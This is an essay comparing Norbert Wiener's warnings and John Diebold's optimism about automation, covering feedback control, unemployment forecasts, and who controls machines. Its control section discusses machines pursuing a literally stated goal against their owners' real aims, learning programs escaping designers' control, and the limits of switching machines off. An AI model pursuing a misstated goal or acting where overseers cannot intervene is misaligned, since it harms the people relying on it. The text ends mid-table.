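# John Diebold's optimism and Norbert Wiener's warnings about automation

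## Who Wiener and Diebold were, and what they meant by automation

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) and John Diebold (1926–2005) were among the first Americans to write at length about factories and offices that would largely run themselves. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. From 1948 he warned that self-regulating machines could put people out of work on a large scale and could carry out purposes that their owners had not thought through. Diebold, a management consultant, gave "automation" its modern meaning in 1952, the design of a whole production or information process as one self-regulating system. He expected the change to come gradually and thought that planning and education could make it a gain for nearly everyone. The two men agreed on most of the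 engineering but disagreed about its consequences, partly because they described the technology differently.

### Two careers that began with anti-aircraft guns

Wiener took his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and joined MIT in 1919. During the Second World War he worked on fire control, the problem of aiming an anti-aircraft gun. Airplanes moved so fast that the gun had to point at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. A human crew could not work that out in time, so a machine had to predict the path and pass the result on. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) credited this work with teaching a generation of engineers to think of messages addressed to machines as well as to people. By his own account, he was convinced as early as 1940 that the automatic factory, a plant with few or no production workers, was coming, and he told Vannevar Bush, who had built large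 calculating machines at MIT.

After the war he combined control engineering, the statistics of communication and the physiology of the nervous system in *Cybernetics* (1948), a technical book that reached a wide audience. *The Human Use of Human Beings* presented the same ideas to general readers without the mathematics. Wiener had already fallen out with the military side of his field. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter in which he refused to give one of his wartime papers to a scientist who was working on guided missiles at an aircraft company.

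Diebold was a generation younger and also came to the subject through anti-aircraft guns. According to SNAC's *John Diebold, 1926-2005*, a biography from the guide to his papers at Harvard Business School, he served on a merchant ship in 1944 and 1945 and noticed that its anti-aircraft controls used crude self-correcting devices. He wondered whether a factory could work on the same principle. At Harvard Business School, where he studied from 1949 to 1951, he led a team of eight that drew up designs for a fully automatic plant making automobile pistons. That project grew into his book *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory*, published in 1952.

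Sheila Beck writes in *Diebold, John Theurer* that the consulting firm where Diebold was a junior employee fired him for advocating computers, and that this is why he founded John Diebold & Associates in 1954. About a hundred computers existed in the world at the time. According to SNAC, much of the new firm's early business was helping clients choose among the very few companies that could program one.

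Diebold earned his living by advising companies on automation, and his clients came to include General Electric, Westinghouse and IBM. He also advised governments and testified to Congress, speaking about the social effects of a change he was paid to bring about. Wiener refused such work. Steve Heims writes in his introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's book that Wiener avoided any corporate or government money that might compromise his independence. He was still willing to talk to managers, and Time magazine reported on a Manhattan dinner where he was guest of honor of the Society for the Advancement of Management.

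The only recorded contact between Diebold and Wiener came before Diebold wrote his book. Two of his Harvard professors suggested that he consult the mathematician John von Neumann at Princeton and Wiener at MIT, and according to SNAC's biography he made both trips. The biography does not include what Wiener told him. No published exchange between them is known, and when Wiener revised his chapter on the automatic factory in 1954, two years after Diebold's book, he did not name Diebold in it. Each addressed the public and had other opponents in view, so theirs was not a debate in the ordinary sense.

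### Feedback, and what the computer added

Both men built their case on feedback, which means measuring the result of an action and using the measurement to correct the next action, as a thermostat does. Suppose a paper mill is making a sheet that should be 100 micrometers thick, and a gauge over the moving sheet measures 110. The controller compares that figure with the target, finds an error of 10, and closes the rollers slightly. The gauge then takes another reading, and the cycle repeats for as long as the machine runs. The correction depends only on the error, so nobody needs to find out whether wet pulp, a worn roller or something else made the sheet too thick.

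The strength of the correction determines whether the error shrinks or grows. If the error at one reading is *e*, and the controller changes the thickness by *k* times that error in the opposite direction, the error at the next reading is (1 − *k*)*e*. If *k* is 0.5, the thickness goes from 110 to 105 to 102.5 and settles near the target. If *k* is 2.5, it goes from 110 to 85 to 122.5, and the swings keep growing.

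Wiener and two colleagues, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow, recognized this second pattern in a human illness. When patients with intention tremor reach for a glass of water, their hand swings wider and wider until they cannot lift the glass. The three men conjectured that voluntary movement works by feedback, and that in these patients the feedback is too strong. To illustrate the theory, Henry Singleton built a small three-wheeled cart at MIT that steered toward a light using two photoelectric cells. When the amplification was turned up too far, the cart approached the light in ever larger swings. Wiener put animals and machines under one science because the same mathematics covers the mill, the cart and the hand.

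Feedback predated the 1940s, and Wiener's standard example of it was the governor on James Watt's steam engine. When the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outward and upward, moving a lever that partly cuts off the steam, and the engine slows. Vacuum tubes later allowed a small voltage to control a large current, so a circuit using almost no power could direct something as heavy as a steel-rolling mill. Engineers could now use circuit theory to design the pattern of control separately and leave the heavy power to a later stage of the system.

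A single feedback loop does one job, so the gauge in the paper mill can only tighten or loosen the rollers. A computer can take readings from many instruments at once and follow rules for choosing between different actions. If the sheet is thick and the pulp is wet, it can increase the drying. If the sheet is thick and the pulp is dry, it can tighten the rollers, and if the sheet has torn, it can stop the line.

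Wiener's 1954 edition describes an automobile factory on this plan in some detail. A high-speed computer controls the order of operations. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and similar instruments serve as its sense organs, and motors, valves and clutches do the physical work. A tape carries the instructions, which the machine may revise in response to what happens on the line. Wiener compared the whole system to a complete animal, and a computer without instruments or motors to an isolated brain that depends on people for its experience.

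He also addressed the objection that computers cost too much. The largest ones then cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he argued that most of that money went into design, because nearly every machine was a new model. If manufacturers built a standard model in tens or twenties, the price might fall to tens of thousands. A smaller machine, good enough to control a factory, might cost a few thousand. He admitted elsewhere in the chapter that he was no expert on the economics.

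Wiener argued that the first industrial revolution had replaced human and animal muscle but left most other human functions alone. The second would extend to what he called "judgments of a low level", meaning the watching, comparing and adjusting that occupied many people in factories and offices.

### What "automation" meant

Diebold made a similar distinction, based on how the work is designed. Under mechanization, as he used the term, an engineer designs the process around a human operator. The machine may supply all the power, but a person must be able to see its dials, reach its levers and keep up with its speed. Under automation, the process need not suit an operator. According to an essay in The American Interest, Diebold therefore thought that a firm had to rethink its processes and machines, and sometimes its product, rather than just add a few new machines or controls to an existing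 plant.

Wiener had noticed much the same thing. He pointed out that the ordinary screw machine already made screws in quantity with hardly any human attention and no special use of feedback. Isolated devices of that kind had existed throughout industrial history, but feedback and the vacuum tube now allowed "a general policy" for building automatic machinery of every sort. He even gave an example of redesigning the product. He suggested that car makers could leave small metal lugs, which a human riveter doesn't need, on an automobile frame so that an automatic drill or riveter would have a fixed surface to find its position by.

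The word "automation" is older than Diebold's book and came from Ford. In April 1947 Delmar Harder, a Ford manufacturing executive, set up an Automation Department whose engineers were to find cheap and reliable ways of moving work from one operation to the next. According to Infostory's *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* (2013), each device had to cost less than $3,000, a little more than an autoworker's annual wages, and had to pay for itself within a year. Harder's rule was for buying devices one at a time and fitting them between machines, which is close to what Diebold later said automation was not.

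It is less certain whether Harder invented the word. Contributors to SIGCIS, a forum for historians of computing, noted that some sources credit him with coining it, but that those sources offer no evidence of a precise origin. Beck records that Diebold acknowledged the earlier use at Ford. Diebold's claim is to the word's broader meaning and to having made it popular.

Even the broader meaning covered a mixed collection of machines. In his 1960 statement to the Joint Economic Committee, the committee of the US Congress that took evidence on automation from 1955, Diebold listed four kinds:

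- Computers, which in most firms meant office machines for payrolls, accounts and records.
- "Detroit automation", in which transfer machines link a row of machine tools and carry each part, such as an engine block, from one to the next. It descends from Harder's program and suits long runs of a single product.
- Process control, in which instruments hold temperature, pressure and flow at set values in a plant with continuous output, such as an oil refinery.
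- Numerical control, in which coded instructions, usually on tape, guide a machine tool. To make a different part, the operator changes the tape and need not rebuild the machine, so the method can pay even for small batches.

These four have less in common than the single name suggests. Process control depends entirely on feedback, a transfer line can run through a fixed sequence with very little of it, and a payroll computer may have no connection to production. Resnikoff goes further in *The Misanthropic Sublime* (2019), a history of the idea in the postwar United States, and argues that "automation" never named a specific technology. He writes that few people could agree on what it described, and that it worked mainly as a way of talking about labor and progress. Diebold's list gives that argument some support, but the word was not necessarily empty, since an engineer can apply Diebold's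 test to a given plant by asking whether the process still has to be built around an operator. Still, anyone who said in the 1950s that automation was spreading quickly, or slowly, might have had any of the four in mind.

The two descriptions also imply different speeds of adoption. In a passage from *Cybernetics* that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that how soon the automatic factory arrived depended only on our willingness to put engineering effort into it, as had been done with radar during the war. On that view, a determined country could have it soon. Under Diebold's definition, each firm must redesign its processes, and perhaps its products, so no crash program could bring automation to every firm at once. That gave Diebold a reason to reject, as he did, the idea that computers would spread quickly through every part of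 the economy.

### The texts

Wiener and Diebold set out their views on automation chiefly in these works, letters and statements:

- 1948: Wiener's *Cybernetics*.
- 1949: Wiener's letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers.
- 1950: the first edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*.
- 1952: Diebold's *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory*.
- 1954: the second edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which Heims found more philosophical and less blunt than the first.
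- 1955: Diebold's first statement to Congress, at the October hearings that the Joint Committee on the Economic Report published as *Automation and Technological Change* (1955). The committee later took the name Joint Economic Committee.
- 1960: Diebold's second statement to the same committee, and Wiener's article in *Science*, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", which came out of a lecture he gave to scientists in 1959.

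## Mass unemployment: Wiener's warning and Diebold's answer

Wiener expected the automatic factory, as industry was then organized, to cause worse unemployment than the Great Depression had. Diebold expected most firms to automate without mass layoffs, and he thought that slow economic growth and poor schooling did more harm than machines. Both men assumed that machines would do much routine work, but they disagreed about how quickly this would happen and what would become of the people who had been doing it.

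### The letter to Walter Reuther

Wiener had tried to reach the unions before he wrote to Reuther. In *Cybernetics* he described talking to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the federation that included Reuther's United Auto Workers. They listened sympathetically, but the talks led to nothing further. He concluded that union officials knew how to handle disputes over wages and conditions but were unprepared for larger questions about the future of labor.

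Wiener tried again after a leading industrial corporation asked him whether it should start making automatic control devices. He described the request in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), dated August 13, 1949. He had no doubt about the technical answer, which was to build a small, fast, inexpensive computer and link it to instruments and motors, on the same plan as the automobile factory in his 1954 edition. Fitting the machine to a particular industry would take skilled programming, which Wiener called "taping", but the apparatus was flexible enough for mass production. He told Reuther that it would undoubtedly lead to "the factory without employees", giving the automobile assembly line as his example.

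In 1949, Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, but that a war could bring it much sooner. If the armed forces took large numbers of workers, industry would have to replace them at once, and a concentrated effort on automatic machinery might cause large-scale unemployment within two years. According to Time's *Come the Revolution*, he told managers at a dinner that the problem would outlast the war because the machines would be cheaper and more efficient than the people they had replaced, so those people would not get their jobs back.

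Wiener turned the corporation down unconditionally. He did not think his refusal would delay anything for long, because the method was so obvious that others would soon propose it. So he offered to support whichever of two policies Reuther's union chose, and he asked for nothing in return. The union could take part in making the machines and secure the profits for an organization that worked for the benefit of labor, or it could try to have the ideas suppressed completely. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for a company with a liberal and honest labor policy, but he confessed that he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

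Neither policy looks workable. To suppress the ideas, the union would have needed the cooperation of every company and laboratory in the field, and Wiener himself warned that the ideas were "very much in the air". Union ownership might have given auto workers a share of the profits, but by itself it would not have helped people in other industries who lost their jobs to the union's machines.

Reuther telegraphed that he was deeply interested and wanted to meet after the union finished negotiating with Ford. But according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Wiener's approaches to labor never led to the coordinated planning he thought necessary. Reuther testified at the 1955 congressional hearings as president of the CIO, and the Joint Committee on the Economic Report recorded that no witness from labor or management opposed automation. Union leaders had chosen to bargain over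 its effects. They wanted attention to the workers who lost jobs or skills, and they were more inclined than employers to expect a much shorter working week.

### The slave-labor argument

In the letter, Wiener warned Reuther that any labor competing with slaves, whether human or mechanical, must accept the working conditions of slaves. He had already argued in *Cybernetics* that no one digging with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected the new machines to undercut people who made routine decisions in the same way. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive the change, as skilled carpenters had survived the first industrial revolution, but an average person of mediocre attainments or less would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He repeated the point in an essay that the New York Times commissioned in 1949, writing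 that the machines could make a routine factory worker not worth hiring at any price. The Times did not print the essay until decades later, as io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* recounts.

The argument is that if a machine and a worker do the same job equally well, an employer has no reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs. As machines get cheaper, the most an employer will pay falls too, eventually to a wage nobody can live on. Working harder helps only a little, and even a generous employer has to compete with firms that have bought the machines.

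Wiener thought it might be a boon for machines to take over disagreeable jobs, but he thought it was harmful to make people compete with machines for a living. His answer in *Cybernetics* was a society based on values other than buying and selling, which he said would take a good deal of planning and struggle to reach.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener went further and predicted a general slump, with unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He reasoned that businesses would install the machines wherever they promised an immediate profit, whatever damage followed. He cited lumber and mining as industries whose owners had taken the profits and left the public to deal with the consequences. The slump might ruin even the industries that had automated, but an individual owner could make his money and get out first.

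Wiener did not explain how lost jobs would turn into a slump. The most likely link is spending, because people without wages buy less, and other firms then lose sales and dismiss workers too. But the money an automated firm saves on wages can also support jobs. If the firm cuts its prices, customers have more to spend on other things, and if it invests the savings, somebody has to build what it orders. Wiener's case therefore depends on these effects being too late or too small to prevent a slump. The one reason he gave for thinking they might be was the speed of the change, especially in a war.

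He also expected automation to have limits. He thought clerical work was as exposed as manual work, but he could not see automatic machinery being used in the corner grocery or the corner garage. Some businesses were too small to afford it, and in others the work varied so much that nearly every job would need a new program. Farm laborers had some protection because the ground, the crops and the weather varied. These exceptions weaken his forecast, because displaced workers might find jobs there. A person cannot make a living at a task that a machine does for almost nothing, but other tasks may remain.

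### What Wiener changed in 1954

The 1950 edition of the chapter ended with the prospect of a decade or more of ruin and despair if the United States kept to its traditional worship of progress and the freedom to exploit. The phrase also appeared in an August 1950 *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* article that Afflictor reprints.

Wiener wrote a new ending for the 1954 edition. He reported that he had since taken part in two big meetings with representatives of business management. He was delighted that a great many of them saw the social dangers of the technology and accepted a duty to use it for people's benefit, not merely for profit. Many dangers remained, he wrote, but he did not feel "as thoroughly pessimistic" as before.

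Wiener did not change the economic argument. Rough Type quotes the passage on slave labor and the coming depression as published in 1950, and the same sentences appear in the revised text. His opinion of some managers had improved, but by his own reasoning that should have reassured him only a little, since a well-meaning manager still faces the price of the machine and competitors who buy it. The political climate may also have affected the new edition. Heims observes in his introduction to the book that a publisher in 1954, at the height of the McCarthy era, would understandably have preferred a focus other than the exploitation of technology for profit.

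### Diebold's case for gradual change

Diebold argued in his 1952 book that automation would come gradually, and he told Congress the same in 1955 and 1960. He expected this because he saw automation as the redesign of a whole process, which a firm cannot do quickly. The pace mattered because Wiener's crisis required many employers to shed workers at about the same time. If each firm took years to automate, Diebold argued, it could usually avoid mass layoffs by retraining some workers and not replacing others who left.

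One insurance office went from 198 workers to 85 after it installed a computer. If, for illustration, a fifth of such a staff left every year and the firm hired nobody, the number would fall to about 158 after one year, then to 127, 101 and 81. The firm would hardly need to dismiss anyone if it spread the change over four years, but it would have to dismiss or transfer about 73 people if it made the change in one.

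Attrition protects people who already have jobs. Either way, the office ends up with 113 fewer positions, and the loss falls partly on people the firm would otherwise have hired. In 1955, the American workforce was growing by more than three-quarters of a million people a year. The automation subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report wrote that it would have to revise its view greatly if automation reduced these newcomers' chances of finding a job.

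Diebold's case therefore depended on growth. He blamed slow growth and poor schooling for the harm to workers. A worker who can learn a new job has a fair chance of finding one in a growing economy, but one with little schooling may find nothing when the economy is stagnant, whatever the reason for losing the last job. The 1955 hearings gave this some support. Nearly all the witnesses expected a shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled labor, and the subcommittee pointed out that mass-produced televisions had created work for repairmen in every town.

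But the people who needed the new jobs could not always get them. The subcommittee heard that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana. The change from steam to diesel locomotives had partly caused persistent unemployment in Altoona, Pennsylvania. The subcommittee was most concerned about middle-aged workers who had spent their lives in one declining industry. A vacancy for an electronics technician in another state was of little use to them, and a national count of jobs gained and lost would not show their difficulty.

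Diebold conceded in 1960 that automation had caused some layoffs and that factory employment was falling. He also admitted that the evidence was weak on both sides. His own knowledge of the subject came largely from his clients, and firms that hire a consultant to plan their automation are probably more careful than most.

### What a computer had to save

Diebold called saving labor the worst reason to automate, and his figures for an office computer help to explain why. Rent was $240,000 a year, and recovering the cost of changing over to the new system took another $92,000 a year. The total of $332,000 would pay about 66 clerks at $5,000 each, so a firm that installed the computer only to cut its payroll would lose money unless it could do without more clerks than that. Diebold thought the better reasons to install one lay in work the firm could not do before.

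The same sum can illustrate Wiener's slave-labor argument from a clerk's point of view, though neither man made this calculation. If the system can replace 100 clerks, its cost of $332,000 comes to $3,320 per clerk. If the clerks ask for more than that, the computer is cheaper, so they would have to accept a pay cut of about a third to keep the work.

Computers were also likely to become much cheaper, as Wiener had predicted. If the rent in this example halved, the whole system would cost $212,000 a year. The 100 clerks could then compete only if each cost $2,120 a year or less. The firm would break even by replacing about 42 clerks, so the computer would be worth renting for smaller offices. Diebold's figures are a good reason to expect slow adoption at 1960 prices, but they also show how a fall in prices would speed it up.

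The illustration leaves out growing demand and new kinds of work. An insurance company with a computer might sell more policies, or offer services that would have been too expensive to run with clerks, and hire people for both. The illustration also depends on the clerks having no other jobs available. If other employers are paying $5,000, nobody has to accept $3,320, and the ceiling applies only to the old task. The clerks' incomes then depend on how many other employers are hiring.

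### From no special laws to a national policy

In 1955 Diebold saw no need for special legislation on automation. The subcommittee agreed, reasoning that the Employment Act of 1946 already made the level of employment a federal concern. It recommended better secondary and higher education, a more effective public employment service, and programs for towns with persistent unemployment. It also thought industry should count the human costs of displacement and retraining against the savings from automation.

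By 1960 Diebold wanted a national policy on technological change. There had been a recession in 1957 and 1958, and the subcommittee had warned that a significant recession could make adjustment much more painful. Diebold still did not expect automation to cause mass unemployment, but he no longer thought existing laws and the efforts of individual firms were enough. This brought him closer to Wiener, who had been calling for planning since *Cybernetics*, though Diebold gave employers a much larger part in it than Wiener had been willing to in 1949.

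### New work, and who pays for the wait

Wiener and Diebold disagree mainly about whether new work appears as fast as old work disappears. If it does, and displaced workers can reach it and learn it, they can leave the tasks that machines have made cheap, and Wiener's wage ceiling does little damage. If new work appears more slowly, Diebold's remedy of better schooling mostly changes who gets the available jobs. Neither man could show which would happen. Wiener's argument about competition did not include an estimate of how many new jobs would appear, and Diebold relied on his experience of particular firms, where he could not see what happened to people who were never hired.

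Diebold and Wiener also disagreed about whether employers could be trusted with the transition. The 1955 subcommittee thought that most of the industrialists it heard understood their responsibilities, but that some people developing labor-saving machines seemed unaware of the wider effects. Meeting those responsibilities would add to the cost of automation. If Diebold's office had to spend a hypothetical $50,000 more a year on retraining and severance pay, the computer would have to replace about 76 clerks to break even instead of 66, and a competitor that simply dismissed its clerks would avoid the expense. Diebold relied on firms to accept such costs, but Wiener, when he wrote to Reuther, could not name one he would trust with the machines.

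## Control: who decides what the machines are for

Wiener and Diebold considered two questions about controlling the new machines. The first, a political question, is who chooses the purposes the machines serve. The second is whether a machine carries out the purpose its users really have. Either problem can occur without the other. A dictator's computer may do exactly what he wants, and a computer may ruin an honest factory owner by following his instructions to the letter. Wiener started with the political question in 1947 and did not develop a full argument on the second until 1960. Diebold's published reply to him is almost entirely about the political question, on which they mostly agreed.

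### Power in few hands

In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, dated November 1947, Wiener worried mainly about the people who would control the new technology. Some hoped that the new science would improve our understanding of society enough to outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. Wiener called this "a very slight hope", because he thought that power always collected in the hands of the most unscrupulous. He believed that suppressing the work would only leave it to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He thought scientists could at best help a large public understand the work and keep their own research to fields remote from war and exploitation.

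In the same introduction, Wiener mentioned Samuel Butler, the English novelist who had imagined machines ruling mankind in *Erewhon* (1872). He wrote that Butler's idea was no longer a metaphor and was now an immediate problem. But he immediately turned to wages and slave labor, and in this passage he did not discuss a machine carrying out the wrong purpose.

Père Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, took the political question further in a review of *Cybernetics* that *Le Monde* printed on December 28, 1948. Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information on such things as production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of the population, and work out how a situation would probably develop. He compared government to a game with very many players. A state with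 such a machine would be the best-informed player at every level, and it could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation.

Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. The volume of information was a serious obstacle, and the rules of the human game kept changing, partly because the players reacted to each result. He cited the Gallup Poll's experience in the 1948 election as an example. He thought prediction could become stable only if most people were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, or were willing to leave their decisions to a privileged few.

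Wiener replied that he feared one group of people would use governing machines to increase its control over everyone else. He did not fear that the machine would rule on its own, because it was "far too crude and imperfect" for that. Leaders might not even need the machine if their political techniques were as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as a mechanical procedure. Wiener believed the United States and the Soviet Union were already making policy this way, with the help of game theory, the mathematical study of strategy among opponents. He also counted corporations, armies and government bureaus as machines when they used people as "cogs and levers and rods". His distrust of employers, which had shaped his letter to Reuther, was part of this wider distrust of organizations.

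### Know-what and the monkey's paw

By 1949 Wiener was also writing about machines that carry out the wrong purpose. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) includes excerpts from an essay that the New York Times had commissioned from him and then left unprinted. In the essay, Wiener warned that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father gets a talisman that grants three wishes. He wishes for £200, and an official from the factory where his son works arrives to tell him that the machinery has killed the young man and to give him £200 as consolation. The father wishes his son back, hears a ghost at the door, and uses his last wish to send it away.

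Wiener used the story again in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he also distinguished know-how, the skill to achieve a purpose, from know-what, the judgment about which purposes to pursue. He thought Americans had plenty of know-how and very little know-what. His example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano but was interested only in the mechanism, not the music.

Wiener moved from the engineer to the father within two pages, but the two make different mistakes. The engineer has no good purpose for his machine. The father has an ordinary purpose, and he knows he does not want his son to die, but he does not mention it because no one asking a person for money would need to. Better judgment about purposes would help the engineer more than the father, who struggles to put everything he cares about into the request.

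In the 1954 edition, Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn would be completely literal-minded, like the monkey's paw. One that can learn would be more like the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, who comes out of the bottle intending to kill the fisherman who freed him. It would not be obliged to decide as we would have decided. He gave a more technical example of a chess machine that learns. If its designers fix the rules of chess, the machine can change its tactics but must go on playing chess. If they leave the rules open to learning, it may switch to some other task without notice.

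Wiener's views on learning machines fluctuated. In the 1949 essay, he wrote that every degree of independence we gave a machine was a degree of possible defiance. But Arthur Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a calmer 1952 paper in which Wiener said the danger lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and denied that machines had an independent will. At that time he also thought machines would remain far less complex than the brain.

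### The argument of 1960

Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had meanwhile written a program that learned to play checkers. Wiener used it as evidence in his *Science* article of May 1960. The argument of Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, can be set out in four steps:

1. A machine carries out the goal that people give it, as they have stated it.
2. People often state a goal that differs from what they want.
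3. A machine that is very fast, or that learns, may do serious harm before anyone understands what it is doing.
4. So people who start such a machine must make sure beforehand that the stated goal is the one they want.

Wiener's example of a badly stated goal was a bottle factory programmed to maximize production. The owner could go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsalable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose that a bottle costs 6 cents to make and sells for 10 cents, and that customers buy 50,000 a month. The factory earns $1,600 a month if it makes 40,000 bottles and $2,000 if it makes 50,000. Profit rises with output up to that level, so a trial run would not reveal the problem. At 100,000 bottles a month, however, the owner spends $6,000 and takes in $5,000. After six months he has lost $6,000 and has 300,000 unsold bottles,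 even though the factory has worked as programmed, because he wanted profit but set output as the goal.

A faster machine makes the same mistake more expensive. If the factory could produce 200,000 bottles a month, and the owner still took six months to find out, he would have 900,000 unsold bottles. Wiener pointed out that human supervision is itself a feedback process, so it needs information as well as the power to act. He compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. An owner who can switch the machine off but has no current sales figures has much the same problem. Wiener conceded that people might, in principle, eventually understand any machine they built, but he warned that they might do so only after it had finished the job.

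Learning adds to the difficulty because the program changes its own method. A checkers program of the kind Wiener described scores each possible move by weighting factors such as captured pieces and mobility. Suppose a piece counts 3 and a unit of mobility counts 1. A move that captures one piece but loses two units of mobility scores 1. Another move that gains two units scores 2, so the program selects it. The program then analyzes its past games and raises the weight of a piece to 5 because that fits the winning games better. The capture now scores 3, so the program selects it instead. The programmer chose the factors and the method of revising the weights, but the program calculated the new weight from its own games.

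After ten to twenty hours of play, Samuel's checkers program could beat him. Wiener concluded that it had escaped "from the completely effective control" of its maker. That is true of its moves, but the program still played to win at checkers, as Samuel had intended, and he could stop it whenever he liked. Wiener later said that it beat Samuel only until Samuel learned a little more about the game. The program therefore supports the claim that designers may not foresee a machine's methods, but not the claim that a machine will drop the goal it was given.

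A learning machine's unforeseen methods matter more when they can do damage outside a game. Wiener thought it likely that the military would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there were enough of them to teach it anything. It would have to learn from war games, in which people had written the rules for victory. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" in a war the country did not survive.

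Wiener wanted people to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they had in mind, but his warning applies only to machines that we cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started. Another safeguard is therefore to keep the ability to interfere. In the bottle factory, ordinary feedback from a gauge that stopped the line when the warehouse held 20,000 bottles would prevent the bankruptcy. But an engineer has to think of the warehouse before he can put a gauge in it, so such feedback protects the owner only against mistakes that somebody has foreseen.

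In a chapter added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, Wiener responded to the argument that we can always turn the machines off. He wrote that this works only if we know when the danger point has come, and that having built the machine does not guarantee we will know. Turning the machine off is a good safeguard for a slow process with visible results, but a much weaker one for a missile system that might leave its operators only minutes to decide.

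### Diebold's answer

In his 1960 statement to the Joint Economic Committee, Diebold quoted Wiener's warning that people would accept machine-made decisions without much inquiry into the motives and principles behind them. He granted that man could become a cog, but he answered that "machines are only machines" and that people must decide how to use them. He also maintained that automation "does not 'cause' anything". On this view, a manager is responsible for the result whether he follows a computer's output without thinking or uses it to treat his staff badly. Diebold's remedy was a broad education that would develop people's judgment.

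Wiener could have accepted nearly all of this. A few pages before the sentence Diebold quoted, Wiener had written that the danger to society came "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". He made a similar point in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report. He said that machines were there for people to use, and that trouble would come if people left the decisions to them out of laziness or cowardice. He thought people were using computers intelligently in about 10 percent of cases. In his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), quoted in The Marginalian (2019), he wrote that machines might help us only by making "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence". Diebold's education in judgment was a way to prepare people for such demands, and it comes close to what Wiener meant by know-what.

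But immediately after the sentence Diebold quoted, Wiener warns that anyone who accepts machine decisions in this way will sooner or later end up in the position of the father in the story of the monkey's paw. Telling the father that people must decide how to use the paw would not have helped him, because he did decide, and his wish was reasonable. Diebold's answer covers people who leave the choice to the machine and people who choose badly, but not someone who chooses sensibly and leaves something out of the instructions. Education might help a little, since a more thoughtful factory owner might ask what would happen when the market was full, but he would still have to wait just as long for his sales figures.

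Wiener's proposal for nuclear weapons in the 1964 interview would have kept the decision with people. He wanted machines to show commanders what would happen if they pushed the button under many different circumstances, and when not to push it, rather than tell them when to push it. This fits well with Diebold's principle, but someone still has to state the goal by writing the criteria for judging the simulated wars, and Wiener pointed out in the same interview that there were no experts in atomic war.

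### Samuel's refutation

Samuel made a stronger case than Diebold did, and he knew the checkers program better than anyone. His refutation of Wiener appeared in *Science* on September 16, 1960. In extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Except for an occasional malfunction, it puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer has laid down. It can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

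This seriously weakens one part of the 1960 article. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible, and Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves had dominated their Roman owners. As machines improved, he wrote, the catastrophe that Butler foresaw came nearer. But a Greek slave already had wishes of his own, while Samuel's program had none and did not gain any by getting better at checkers. Wiener did not explain how a machine would come to want power, and his stories about genies somewhat obscured that omission.

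Samuel's objection does not refute the bottle factory example, because the example does not depend on a machine having a will. The owner himself ordered the factory to maximize production, and he goes bankrupt when it fills the warehouse by following rules he approved. This outcome is consistent with Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from.

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that has not gone in is also ambiguous. It may mean that the program and its data determine the result, which is true of the checkers program, or that the programmer knows the result in advance, which Samuel could hardly have meant about a program that beat him. Wiener had rejected the same saying four months earlier, at the start of his article, because people took it to mean that a machine must always remain open to human correction. To answer him, Samuel needed to show that a programmer can discover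 the consequences of his instructions in time to change them, but the reprinted extracts contain no argument for this.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1981 he judged that Wiener's fears had been "largely unjustified". By then he could point to two decades in which computers had done a great deal of good. He also remarked that Wiener's calm in 1952 had rested partly on the belief that computers would always be severely limited, and that their speed and complexity had since grown beyond anything Wiener could have foreseen. This counts against Samuel's reassurance, because Wiener argued that the danger grows as machines get faster. Twenty years of experience with slower, simpler machines could not establish whether Wiener's fears were justified, and AI systems have since provided more direct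 evidence.

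## Whose forecasts held up better

Diebold's general forecasts about work held up better than Wiener's, although several of Diebold's predictions about specific inventions were decades too early. The unemployment rates in the table are official US annual averages.

| Forecast | Due date and conditions | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
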